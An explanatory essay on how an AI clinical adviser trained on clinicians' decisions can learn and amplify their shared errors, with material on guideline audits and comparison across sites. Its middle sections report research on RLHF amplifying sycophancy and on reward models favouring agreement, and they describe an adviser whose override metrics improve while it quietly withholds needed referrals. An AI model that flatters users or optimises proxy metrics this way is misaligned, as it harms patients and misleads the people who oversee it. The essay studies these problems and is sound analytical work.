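On the questions that most people got wrong, it was better to choose the less confident answer, which was correct 31.9% of the time. Koriat explains this by assuming that people draw on a shared set of cues. If most cues point to one answer, most people choose it and feel sure of it, whether or not it is right. For example, people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia tend to be more confident than those who correctly say Canberra.

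These were quick judgments by laypeople, and clinicians with years of feedback may know their limits better. But emergency doctors who all learned to look for chest pain also share a cue, so they might well be most confident where it misleads them.

### Treating departures from consensus as mistakes

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, had earlier used agreement to decide which clinical decisions were good enough to learn from. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, to intensive-care records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. They first learned a reward from all the records and scored each patient's treatment by how far it fell short of the best action under that reward. In their main analysis, they discarded the worst-scoring half and relearned the reward from the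 rest.

This is one round of the same alternation, with weights of zero and one. Singh and colleagues contrast their approach with work that treats a clinician's departure from a learned policy as the clinician's error, but their own rating step does something similar to a lesser degree.

Bovenzi and colleagues found no association between discarded treatment and death in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). This result doesn't support the label "suboptimal", but it doesn't prove that the discarded treatments were just as good either. The researchers note that death is only one outcome and that patients were not equally ill to begin with. They also acknowledge that an inaccurate first model could lead the method to discard relevant data.

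They report that, among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients would benefit more than White patients from consensus treatment. They measure this benefit with the learned reward, so the finding shows that Black patients' treatment departed further from the consensus. It doesn't show whether those patients would have been healthier with the consensus treatment.

Language-model training now uses the same assumption. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene method to people's preferences between answers and gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. Among five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote has a consistency score of 1, while a 3–2 vote scores only 0.03. A further formula keeps every training weight above one half. Giving more weight to agreement makes sense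 when disagreement comes from careless labelling, but if the annotators share an error, their unanimous mistakes get the greatest weight.

### Ratings that do not depend on agreement

Credentials are the easiest alternative. A clinician's specialty training and years of practice don't change with the reward model, so they can't become part of the feedback loop. But they are a crude measure of capability. The 40 dermatologists in the skin-cancer data all had at least five years' experience with the imaging technique, yet their accuracy varied substantially. Kurvers and colleagues describe the link between accuracy and signs such as experience or reputation as often poorly understood and dependent on context. Credentials also don't help if the most qualified clinicians share the error.

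Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, tests experts directly. *Expert Elicitation* explains that experts answer the questions of interest together with calibration questions from their own field, whose true values are known. Their performance on the calibration questions determines how much weight their other answers receive.

The method is designed for uncertain quantities, such as the failure rate of a component. An expert might give ranges that should each contain the true value 90% of the time, so about 18 of the ranges for 20 calibration questions should contain it. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane describe one score for this statistical accuracy and another for how informative the answers are, since an expert could always capture the true value by giving enormously wide ranges. They call the method "fairly demanding".

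For clinicians, the equivalent would be a set of cases with known answers. Suppose the ten clinicians each take a test of 50 cases, ten of them difficult. The dissenter gets about 45 right and each of the others about 37, while chance would typically produce a difference of only about 3, so the test ranks them correctly. If the test contained only ordinary cases, everyone would get about 45 right and the test would not reveal the shared error. A test built from textbook examples could easily leave out the difficult cases.

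Test results may also only partly predict performance in real work. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that choosing people by screening test scores produced modest gains in group accuracy on a real-world task.

Even a perfect overall score would not give the dissenter enough weight to outvote nine colleagues. The separate results for the ten difficult cases are more useful, because they show that the nine clinicians are right about only one of them. The developer could then stop training on the nine clinicians' decisions in such cases, but only if the test's author had thought to include cases of that kind.

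## How does the error spread once the learned reward guides the advice?

If nobody finds the shared error, it can spread when the system uses the learned reward to choose its advice. The system may recommend the wrong action far more often than the experts chose it. Once it stops recommending the right action, clinicians can no longer accept that advice, so the model no longer gets the evidence that might have corrected it.

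### From a modest gap to nearly every case

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies how training on a learned reward changes a language model's behaviour. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false, but the paper's mathematics applies to any attribute of an output.

RLHF usually trains a model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each output by an exponential factor:

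new probability = original probability × e^(λ × reward) / Z

Here λ (lambda) is the optimisation strength, which is greater when the penalty is weaker. Z is the average of e^(λ × reward) over the original outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two options, the formula becomes

new odds = original odds × e^(λ × reward gap)

In the earlier example of 100 clinicians, expertise weighting put the worse option ahead by 0.78. Suppose that the system at first recommends each option half the time:

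| Optimisation strength λ | Share of recommendations for the worse option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 8 | 99.8% |

The clinicians chose the worse option in about 48 of their 100 decisions, but with λ = 4, the system recommends it 96% of the time. Two rounds of training at λ = 4 have the same effect as one round at λ = 8, if the second round starts from the result of the first and the reward stays the same.

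A system that always shows the highest-scoring action, as Singh and colleagues propose, effectively has an unlimited λ. A score gap of 0.01 then does as much damage as a gap of 0.78.

Optimisation doesn't create the error. If the model had learned the true gap of 1 in favour of the treatment, λ = 4 would have raised the treatment's share to 98%.

### What optimisation favours

Outputs with the same attribute can have very different rewards, so a single gap is often too simple. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g be 1 if an output has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be its reward. Then

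new rate − original rate = Cov(g, e^(λr)) / Z

The attribute becomes more common exactly when the covariance over the original outputs is positive, meaning that outputs with the attribute tend to have larger exponential factors. Under weak optimisation, the attribute spreads if outputs that have it receive higher rewards on average.

The effect also depends on how often the original model produces the attribute. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes if the model almost never produces it. But a rate of 1% is not low enough, since a gap of 0.78 and λ = 4 would still raise it to 19%.

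Under strong optimisation, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that half of a model's answers agree with the user and all of these score 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 99% score 0 and 1% score 5. The agreeing answers score higher on average, and with λ = 0.5 their share rises from 50% to 60%. With λ = 2 it falls to 3%, because the rare corrective answers that score 5 now make up most of the output. If correct answers have the higher average and a few wrong answers have the extreme scores, strong optimisation can produce mostly wrong answers, and a developer who checks only average scores would miss this.

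### How the annotators' bias gets in

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to comparisons between an answer that has the attribute and one that lacks it. Let P be the probability that people prefer the answer with the attribute. The relevant measure of bias is

bias = average of log[P / (1 − P)]

If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the average reward gap. A positive bias therefore leads to amplification under weak optimisation.

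The agreeing answer can win most comparisons even when the bias is negative. Suppose people prefer it 65% of the time in four fifths of the comparisons, but only 5% of the time in the rest. It wins 53% of comparisons overall, yet the bias is about −0.09, because heavy losses count for more than narrow wins. If the clinicians are a mixture of careful and erratic, their choices are also likely not to fit the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, the result is guaranteed only if the bias exceeds a margin that allows for the misfit.

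One possible source of the bias is that people favour answers that match their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that this tendency is strongest when the person who asks the question also judges the answer. Experts who use an AI adviser are nearly always in that position. For example, the clinician treating a patient also judges the advice.

To test whether reward models favour agreement, the researchers used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses per prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

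They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the sign of the gap predicts the direction of the change. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because the two sets of responses were produced with different instructions, and the reward models may have given higher scores to the more encouraging style of the agreeing ones.

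Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep them from becoming more common than they were before training. In the clinical example, a penalty of 0.78 would reduce the worse option from 96% of recommendations back to 50%, but a correct system would rarely recommend it.

### Reward models that exaggerate a cue

So far, the reward model has reproduced the experts' preferences and optimisation has magnified them. Real reward models can also give a cue more weight than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with five features of AI-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They rewrote answers to increase one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then had both people and models pick the better version.

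The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of a reward model, so people mildly disliked what the model rewarded.

The training data offer a partial explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on such data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon tests. The data favored jargon slightly, perhaps because it often came with better content, and the models seem to have learned a strong preference for it.

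The results were different for sycophancy and lists. Reward models favored sycophantic responses no more than people did, although language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. For lists, reward models conflicted with the human majority in only about 15% of cases, because people liked lists too. The test treats the majority as correct, so it can't show whether that preference is a mistake.

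Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the average conflict to 32.5% by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was rejected. But conflict over lists and sycophancy rose slightly. The reward models hadn't been overvaluing those features, so the extra training made them undervalue both.

### Advice that disappears

New decisions could still correct an exaggerated preference if they kept contradicting it. Singh and colleagues describe how this correction can fail, which they call the no-self-correction problem. In their example, clinicians at the imagined organisation from earlier refer too few heart-failure patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override advice to refer, so the reward model lowers its score for referral and the system recommends it less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, but their records show only that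 their heart failure deteriorated, not that the system withheld useful advice.

Singh and colleagues give no figures, so suppose a clinic treats 1,000 such patients a year and 50 need a cardiologist. At first the system follows guidelines and recommends referral for all 50, but the clinicians override 40 of these recommendations. They also override 95 of the 950 recommendations for other patients. After retraining, the system recommends treating the 50 in primary care. The clinicians would have accepted a referral for ten of them, but automation bias leads them to follow the new advice for five of those ten.

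| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that clinicians override | 135 of 1,000 (13.5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Decisions about the 50 patients that match the retrained model's preference | 40 | 45 |
| Patients who need a cardiologist and see one | 10 | 5 |

The system has become worse for patients, but the metrics usually used to monitor it have improved. Clinicians override it less often, and the reward model fits their decisions better than before. Capability estimates have also stabilised, because ratings based on agreement are now higher for clinicians who never refer.

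Singh and colleagues warn that all three measures can mislead in this way, but later in the paper they propose override rates as a measure of progress. They consider the learning problem approximately solved in a domain when clinicians with high and low capability both rarely override the advice, a test the imagined clinic could pass.

The claim that no evidence of the mistake can reach the model slightly overstates the problem. Five clinicians still refer their patients against the advice, and the system can record referral as their preferred action. But the record now has 5 decisions for referral and 45 against, compared with 10 and 40 before. A model fitted to these decisions would put the reward for referral 2.2 below the alternative's instead of 1.4 below, so retraining makes the error worse. If the system showed nothing in place of the withdrawn advice, it would have no overrides to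 record.

### Why wrong rejections last

Lenders have a similar problem, because they must approve a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. Such outcomes are called selective labels. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a lender who always acts on the current best estimate may never correct a wrong rejection.

In their proof, a tenth of applicants belong to a group that the lender can learn nothing about from other applicants. Suppose loans to this group have an average net value of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1. After 25 loans, there is still a 16% chance that the average result looks unprofitable. If it does, the lender stops approving the group, gets no more data about it and permanently loses good customers. A wrong approval is easier to correct, because the defaults show up in the data.

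That lender's initial mistake came from bad luck, but an error shared among experts makes such a mistake close to certain. The system's advice can also change what experts do later, as it did for the five clinicians who stopped referring. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines both problems in one model, where the decision-maker sees only some outcomes and its decisions change future data.

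Hospital alerts provide examples of bad advice being easier to notice than missing advice. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in systems that confused different forms of a drug, such as tablets and eye drops. Hospitals found three of the wrongly firing alerts through comments from clinicians who overrode them. One clinician wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" in response to advice that made sense only for the oral or intravenous drug.

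Another alert should have suggested help for smokers who wanted to quit, but it did not appear for those who used a nasal spray for dry eyes, because the spray contains the same ingredient as an anti-smoking pill. Clinicians could not override the alert for these patients because they never saw it. One of the paper's authors found the fault after he happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and checked his hospital's drug lists.

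Even outcome data can come to support the error. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient and others like them go without it and die. When the model is retrained on these deaths, it lowers its prediction for such patients to 0%.

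A system can also stop giving good advice because that advice worked. If a warning prompts doctors to prevent a dangerous fall in blood pressure, the data show no fall, and the warning looks like a false alarm. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* cautions that retraining on such data may remove the signals that made a system useful.

### Showing suppressed advice again

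Singh and colleagues suggest monitoring which recommendations the system has stopped making and occasionally surfacing low-ranked ones "against held-out validation cases", which seems to mean stored cases and not live patients. Running the system on stored cases puts nobody at risk, and it would quickly show that recommendations to refer had fallen from 50 a year to none. But it can't produce new evidence about what happens when a clinician follows the advice.

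The system has to show the advice in practice to get that evidence. An old method, "apple tasting", randomly accepts some cases it would otherwise reject, and does so less often over time. Jiang and colleagues propose a more targeted method, which approves a case if its estimated value plus a margin for uncertainty exceeds the cut-off. They prove that it learns faster than approving everyone for a while and then fixing the rule. By their bounds, halving the average loss takes about four times as many rounds with their method and about eight times as many with the alternative.

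That targeted method is poorly suited to a shared error. Its margin shrinks as data accumulate. After thousands of overrides, the model would be confident in its error, so referral would stay hidden. Random display is generally less efficient, but it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

A more basic limit of resurfacing is that the same clinicians respond to the advice. If they still believe that referral is unnecessary, they will again override it 80% of the time, and the model will learn the same error from the new data. Resurfacing the advice helps if clinicians have changed their minds or new colleagues have joined. Otherwise, it is useful mainly because a few clinicians accept the advice, and the system can then track what happens to their patients.

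This can be slow. If the imagined clinic showed the referral advice for a random tenth of the 50 patients, that would be five patients a year, and clinicians would accept the advice for about one of them. Collecting 100 accepted referrals in a year would take a hundred such clinics, and comparing those patients fairly with the others would still be difficult.

Exploration also has drawbacks. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) points out that accepting everyone during an initial learning period produces many wrong acceptances, and favours spreading the exploration over time. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of spam filtering in which apple tasting did worse than acting on the best current estimate.

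Clinicians also have limited patience for advice they consider irrelevant. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* used override patterns to recommend turning off four alerts and refining others, changes expected to remove 32% of irrelevant alerts. Withdrawing such alerts is often sensible, and bringing them back at random would undo some of the benefit.

The ethical objection to exploration with patients is that one person bears a risk so that the system can give better advice to others. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) acknowledges that exploration can be unfair to individuals, but adds that a lack of it can cause "a catastrophic failure to learn", which may be unfair too.

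The objection is more serious for some advice than for others. If guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor and the patient can safely take it, showing the suppressed recommendation offers the patient ordinary good care. Promoting a treatment that both the guidelines and the model rank low is much harder to justify. Clinicians can refuse the advice, but this protects patients only partly, since even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment followed many wrong suggestions. Such a test should meet the standards of a clinical trial, including genuine uncertainty about which option is better and independent ethical review. The system should also label any recommendation that isn't its top choice, because clinicians would otherwise assume that it is.

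Hospitals sometimes randomise advice in routine care. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a nine-month pilot trial of alerts about blood-thinner prescriptions. The trial randomly assigned 134 clinicians to alerts with or without an option to refer the patient to a pharmacist, and only one clinician asked to be left out. But both groups received the alerts, and neither received advice that the researchers believed to be worse. The trial shows that clinicians will tolerate random variation in how a system presents its advice, but random variation in the advice itself would ask much more of them.

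## What can comparison with guidelines detect?

A clinical guideline recommends an action for a type of patient regardless of what the clinicians in the training data did. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the learned reward with guidelines to detect amplification bias and to find good advice that the system has stopped giving. They don't explain how to run such an audit, but the steps are not complicated.

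### How a guideline audit works

The auditor first turns each recommendation into a rule that software can apply. "Give SGLT2 inhibitors to patients with heart failure" becomes an action (start the drug) and a list of conditions, such as a diagnosis of heart failure, adequate kidney function and no earlier bad reaction to the drug. She then collects stored cases that meet every condition and some that fail exactly one. The cases that fail one condition show whether the model recommends the drug too widely.

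Next, she has the reward model score every possible action in each case, including actions the system no longer shows. She then compares the highest-scoring action with the one the guideline recommends. She should also repeat each case under every payment contract. If the drug scores highest under one contract and a referral scores highest under another, payment has influenced the advice.

The auditor should count agreement separately for each recommendation. In the imagined clinic from the previous section, the retrained system never recommends referral for the 50 patients in 1,000 who need a cardiologist. If it follows the guideline for everyone else, overall agreement is 95%, but agreement on referral is 0 out of 50.

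Singh and colleagues' system starts out with guideline-based advice, before it has learned anything from overrides. A developer who keeps a copy of that first version can run it next to the current one on the same patients and list the recommendations that only the old version makes. The list shows directly what advice has disappeared. (For the same reason, high agreement in the first few weeks means very little, because the system is still repeating the guideline.)

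Finally, the auditor sorts the disagreements by strength of evidence. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019) explains how American and European heart guidelines grade their recommendations. Level A means several randomised trials or one large one, level B means a single trial or observational studies, and level C means expert opinion only. A separate class gives the strength of the advice. Class I means clinicians should do something, class III means they should not, and classes IIa and IIb cover less certain advice. Disagreements with class I, level A recommendations deserve attention first.

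### Three explanations for a disagreement

If the model prefers a referral where the guideline recommends the drug, the reward may be wrong, the guideline may be wrong, or the patient may differ from the people the guideline is meant for.

The auditor's easiest first step is to look up the eligibility criteria for the trials behind the recommendation and repeat the comparison with only the patients who meet them. If the disagreement disappears, it concerned people about whom the trials provide little evidence. The model may still be wrong about them, but comparison with the guideline can't show whether it is.

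*Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms* (Abaluck, Agha and Shah, 2025) compares patients at the 90th and 10th percentiles of risk. The high-risk patients had a 2.5 times greater increase in serious adverse events after starting treatment, but they were four times less likely to enrol in a trial. A clinician who withholds a drug from a frail patient may therefore be responding to a harm that the trials understated.

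To find out whether the guideline is wrong, the auditor has to review the evidence. She can check whether newer trials contradict the recommendation, whether other treatments have changed since the old trials, and whether the people who wrote the guideline considered harms as carefully as benefits.

If the evidence is strong and recent and the patients match, the reward is probably wrong. A further test is whether clinicians depart from the guideline more often when the benefit of following it is small. Clinicians with useful extra knowledge should withhold a drug mainly from patients who would benefit little from it. This test requires an estimate of each patient's benefit.

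### Were the doctors wrong to depart from the guideline?

In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) obtained such estimates for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Doctors prescribe them for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. The drugs prevent many strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding.

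In 2006, an American guideline began to base the decision on a score called CHADS2. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. The guideline recommended an anticoagulant for patients with at least two points.

The researchers studied 113,270 newly diagnosed patients in the US veterans' health system, whom nearly 5,800 doctors saw between 2002 and 2013. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score. After that mention, the share of low-scoring patients the doctors treated fell by 4.7 percentage points, while the share of high-scoring patients they treated rose by only 1.7 points, which could be chance. Even doctors who had mentioned the score departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases, so they were not simply unaware of the score.

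To judge those departures, Abaluck and colleagues used data from eight randomised trials and a machine-learning method that estimates how a drug's effect varies between patients. For patients at the 10th percentile of benefit, an anticoagulant reduced the risk of stroke by 4 percentage points. At the 90th percentile, it reduced the risk by 10 points. The researchers applied these estimates to the veterans and compared different ways of handing out the same number of treatments:

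| Who gets the drug | Share of preventable strokes prevented |
|---|---|
| The patients whom doctors chose | 49.8% |
| The patients with the highest CHADS2 scores | 59% |
| The patients with the largest estimated benefit | 62% |

The doctors treated 49.8% of patients and prevented about as many strokes as if they had chosen those patients at random. Strictly following the score would have prevented 18% more strokes, and following the full estimates would have prevented 24% more. If every doctor had known about the score but followed it no more strictly, the number of strokes prevented per bleed caused would have risen by only 1%.

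Abaluck and colleagues found few signs that the doctors knew something the score leaves out. Doctors were only slightly more likely to treat patients whose benefit exceeded what their score suggested. In the trial data, the kinds of patients whom doctors preferred to treat did not benefit more than the estimates predicted. Adding records of falls, frailty, alcohol abuse and earlier bleeding also did little to explain who got the drug.

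This looks like a clear case of shared error that comparison with a guideline could reveal, although the analysis effectively assumed that the drug would cause the same amount of extra bleeding whichever patients got it, because the trials had shown no clear differences between patients.

The same team reconsidered that assumption in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025). Patients who would gain the most protection from stroke also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding even without the drug. The veterans' average bleeding risk was 5.0%, compared with 2.7% for untreated patients in the trials.

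Suppose an anticoagulant cuts one patient's risk of stroke by 10 percentage points and another's by 4, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke. If the drug raises each patient's bleeding risk by 2 points, the first patient gains more (8 points against 2). If it raises the first patient's bleeding risk by 9 points and the second's by 1, the second gains more (3 points against 1), even though the guideline gives the first patient priority.

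If the extra bleeding caused by the drug is unrelated to its benefit, no doctor in the new analysis does better than CHADS2. If the extra bleeding is proportional to the patient's underlying risk, more than 90% of doctors do better than CHADS2, and strict use of the score can be worse than choosing patients at random. Across the trials, the drug's effect on bleeding rose by 0.30 points for each extra point of underlying risk, with a standard error of 0.42, which is compatible with either assumption.

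Abaluck and colleagues also ranked patients by the pooled decisions of all the doctors, and concluded that following this ranking may be better than following existing guidelines. A reward model that learns from doctors' decisions would learn a similar ranking. An auditor would probably have counted the model's departures from CHADS2 as errors after the first study, but would have to leave many of them unresolved after the second.

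### How much of a guideline rests on trials?

Anticoagulants at least had eight trials behind them. Most advice in cardiology rests on less, even though cardiology is a field with many large trials. Fanaroff and colleagues counted the grades of 6,329 recommendations in 51 guidelines:

| Level of evidence | American guidelines | European guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A: several randomised trials or one large one | 8.5% | 14.2% |
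| B: a single trial or observational studies | 50.0% | 31.0% |
| C: expert opinion only | 41.5% | 54.8% |

Firm recommendations that clinicians should or should not do something were not much better supported. Only 12.9% of the American ones and 21.3% of the European ones had level A evidence. The share in the American guidelines ranged from 2.0% for valve disease and congenital heart disease to 14.5% for general cardiology. In American guidelines that replaced an earlier version, the median share fell from 11.7% to 9.0%.

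If an auditor tested a model against 200 American recommendations with this mix, about 17 would have level A evidence and 83 would rest on expert opinion alone. For those 83, the audit would compare the pooled opinion of practising clinicians with that of a committee of their colleagues. Committee members trained in the same specialties and read the same journals, so they may well share the clinicians' error.

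The auditor can still use the grades to see where this is likely. But even a recommendation based on randomised trials can go out of date.

### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, became standard treatment after a heart attack because of trials in the early 1980s. Since then, doctors have learned to reopen blocked arteries quickly, and patients routinely take other drugs, such as statins, that prevent further attacks. Ibanez, Latini and Rossello (2025) point out in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction without Reduced Ejection Fraction* that the advice for patients whose hearts still pump well came from trials that predate this care.

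The REBOOT trial randomly assigned 8,438 patients in Spain and Italy to a beta-blocker or none. All had an ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) above 40%. After a median of 3.7 years, the drugs had made no clear difference to a combined count of deaths, new heart attacks and hospital admissions for heart failure. *Secondary prevention with beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (2026) gives a hazard ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.22), where 1 means no effect and a lower number favours the drug.

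BETAMI–DANBLOCK, a trial with 5,574 patients in Norway and Denmark, found a benefit from beta-blockers. Over about three and a half years, 14.2% of patients on beta-blockers died or had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 16.3% of the others. Most of the difference came from new heart attacks (5.0% against 6.7%), while deaths were almost equal. The American College of Cardiology's *To β or Not to β?* (2026) contrasts this result with two other recent trials that found no benefit.

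Differences in the patients enrolled and the outcomes counted may explain part of the conflict. BETAMI–DANBLOCK accepted patients with an ejection fraction as low as 40% and also counted strokes, unplanned artery procedures and dangerous heart rhythms. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from five trials on 17,801 patients, all with an ejection fraction of at least 50%. Death, a new heart attack or heart failure occurred in 8.1% of patients on beta-blockers and 8.3% of the others. The hazard ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.07, so a modest benefit remains possible. An earlier pooled analysis had suggested a benefit for patients with an ejection fraction between 40% and 49%.

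When Kristensen and colleagues published their results in November 2025, American guidelines still gave beta-blockers a class I recommendation after any heart attack. European guidelines gave them the weaker class IIa for patients without a reduced ejection fraction. By July 2026, newer guidelines suggested that some patients may not need the drugs, according to *After a Heart Attack* (Tzur Gueta, 2026) on the Israeli news site Ynet.

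In 2020, a reward model trained on the decisions of cardiologists who prescribed beta-blockers to nearly everyone would have agreed with the guideline. To an auditor, a cardiologist who omitted the drug for a patient with normal heart function would have appeared wrong. Evidence grades might not have alerted the auditor, because the advice came from randomised trials. An auditor therefore also needs to record when those trials took place and what other treatment their patients received. The difference between American and European advice would also have hinted at the error, but only weakly, since both favoured the drugs.

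### When the guideline uses the same wrong number

An audit can also miss an error when the guideline, the clinicians and the model all rely on the same faulty measurement. Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with the patient's age and sex. A widely used American formula from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

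For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 2.5 mg/dL, the formula gave about 27 if he was White and 31 if he was Black. Guidelines recommend seeing a kidney specialist below 30, so only the White patient qualified. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race, which gives about 29 for both patients, so both now qualify.

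Before the change, an audit would have found nothing wrong with a model that advised against referring the Black patient. The laboratory reported 31, the clinician and the model were both given that figure, and the auditor would have applied the guideline's cut-off to it. After the change, the same model would fail the audit if the auditor recalculated the old results.

She could have found the difference earlier by changing only the patient's recorded race in a test case and checking whether the recommended action changed. That test shows that race changes the advice, but not which advice is right. To find that out, researchers have to measure kidney function directly, for instance by timing how fast the body clears an injected substance. Compared with those measurements, the new formula is imperfect too, because it tends to underestimate kidney function in Black patients and overestimate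 it in others.

### What agreement and disagreement justify

How much an audit can detect depends on whether the guideline's errors are independent of the clinicians'. Suppose each case has two possible actions, and the reward model prefers the wrong one in 10% of cases. Suppose also that the guideline is wrong in 5% of the cases where the model is right. If the guideline's errors are independent, it is also wrong in 5% of the cases where the model is wrong. If the guideline's authors usually share the clinicians' mistakes, that figure might be 80%.

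| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors that the audit flags, per 1,000 cases | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Chance that the model is wrong when it agrees with the guideline | 0.6% | 8.6% |
| Chance that the model is wrong when it disagrees | 68% | 31% |

Agreement between the model and a guideline is strong evidence that the model is right if their errors are independent, but if the errors are shared, agreement lowers the chance of a mistake only from 10% to 8.6%. Agreement with a level C recommendation therefore shows little more than that the model has learned the profession's current view. Agreement with recent, large trials in similar patients justifies much more confidence.

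Disagreement justifies an investigation but not an automatic correction, because even if errors were independent, the guideline would be wrong in about a third of the disagreements. If the recommendation has strong, recent evidence and the patients match those in the trials, the system should keep showing the guideline's advice during the investigation. If the recommendation rests on opinion alone, the auditor has found two groups of experts who disagree, and she needs evidence about patients to decide between them.

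## What can comparison between sites detect?

Comparing hospitals or clinics gives evidence that doesn't depend on a guideline committee. If a mistake comes from one hospital's habits, its clinicians will treat similar patients differently from clinicians elsewhere. Comparison can't detect a mistake the whole profession makes, because every hospital's decisions contain it. Singh and colleagues list multi-site comparison among the outside checks for amplification bias but don't explain how to carry it out.

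### Three hospitals with the same blind spot

Suppose a treatment is truly better than the alternative by 1. Clinicians at hospital A undervalue it by 0.5, those at B by 1.0 and those at C by 1.5. They therefore perceive differences of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and by the Bradley–Terry formula they choose the treatment 62%, 50% and 38% of the time.

A developer who sees these percentages can work backwards to the perceived differences. She learns that B values the treatment 0.5 less than A does, and that C values it 1.0 less than A does. Both figures are correct. But she can't learn that the three hospitals undervalue the treatment by 1.0 on average, because other explanations fit the same percentages:

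| True difference | Bias at A | Bias at B | Bias at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the treatment is better) | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| 0 (the two are equal) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 (the treatment is worse) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This is the same result as the theorem of Ferrara and colleagues, with hospitals in place of annotators. Data from 300 hospitals would leave the same gap.

Comparing the sites is still worthwhile. A system trained only at C would recommend the alternative, and nothing in C's own data would cast doubt on that recommendation. The difference between C and A at least gives the developer a reason to investigate.

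### What the hospitals must share

Even the differences can be measured only if something links the hospitals. The simplest link is a set of shared cases, either similar patients or written cases that clinicians at each hospital judge. If A sees only adults and C sees only children, C's lower rate could be due to its patients as easily as its clinicians.

The developer can compare two hospitals that have no cases in common if a chain of shared cases connects them through other hospitals. If A shares some cases with B, and B shares others with C, the developer can add the two differences to compare A with C, although the result is less precise. If each difference has a standard error of 0.1, the sum has a standard error of about 0.14. If no chain connects two groups of hospitals, Ferrara and colleagues' result applies only within each group. The decisions also have to vary. If C's clinicians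 never choose the treatment, the developer can infer from the fit that they value it less, but can't get a finite estimate of how much less.

When two hospitals treat different kinds of patients, clinicians who work at both can link them. If a clinician treats adults at A and children at C, the developer can compare her with her colleagues at each hospital, and so compare the two groups of colleagues with each other. This works only if she has the same bias at both hospitals, and research on cardiologists suggests that she probably doesn't.

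### Cardiologists who move

A cardiologist treating a heart attack can order an early catheterisation or start with drugs and wait. From 1998 to 2012, the share of patients who had the procedure within two days was below 41% in the fifth of American regions that used it least, and above 53% in the fifth that used it most. Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, studied what happened when cardiologists moved between regions.

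The working-paper version, Molitor (2016), follows 19,945 cardiologists, of whom 3,089 moved. Molitor compared movers who left the same region for different ones. He excluded each mover's own patients from the regional rates so that those patients could not make the mover appear to match the region. Before moving, cardiologists who later went to high-use regions practised much like those who went to low-use regions.

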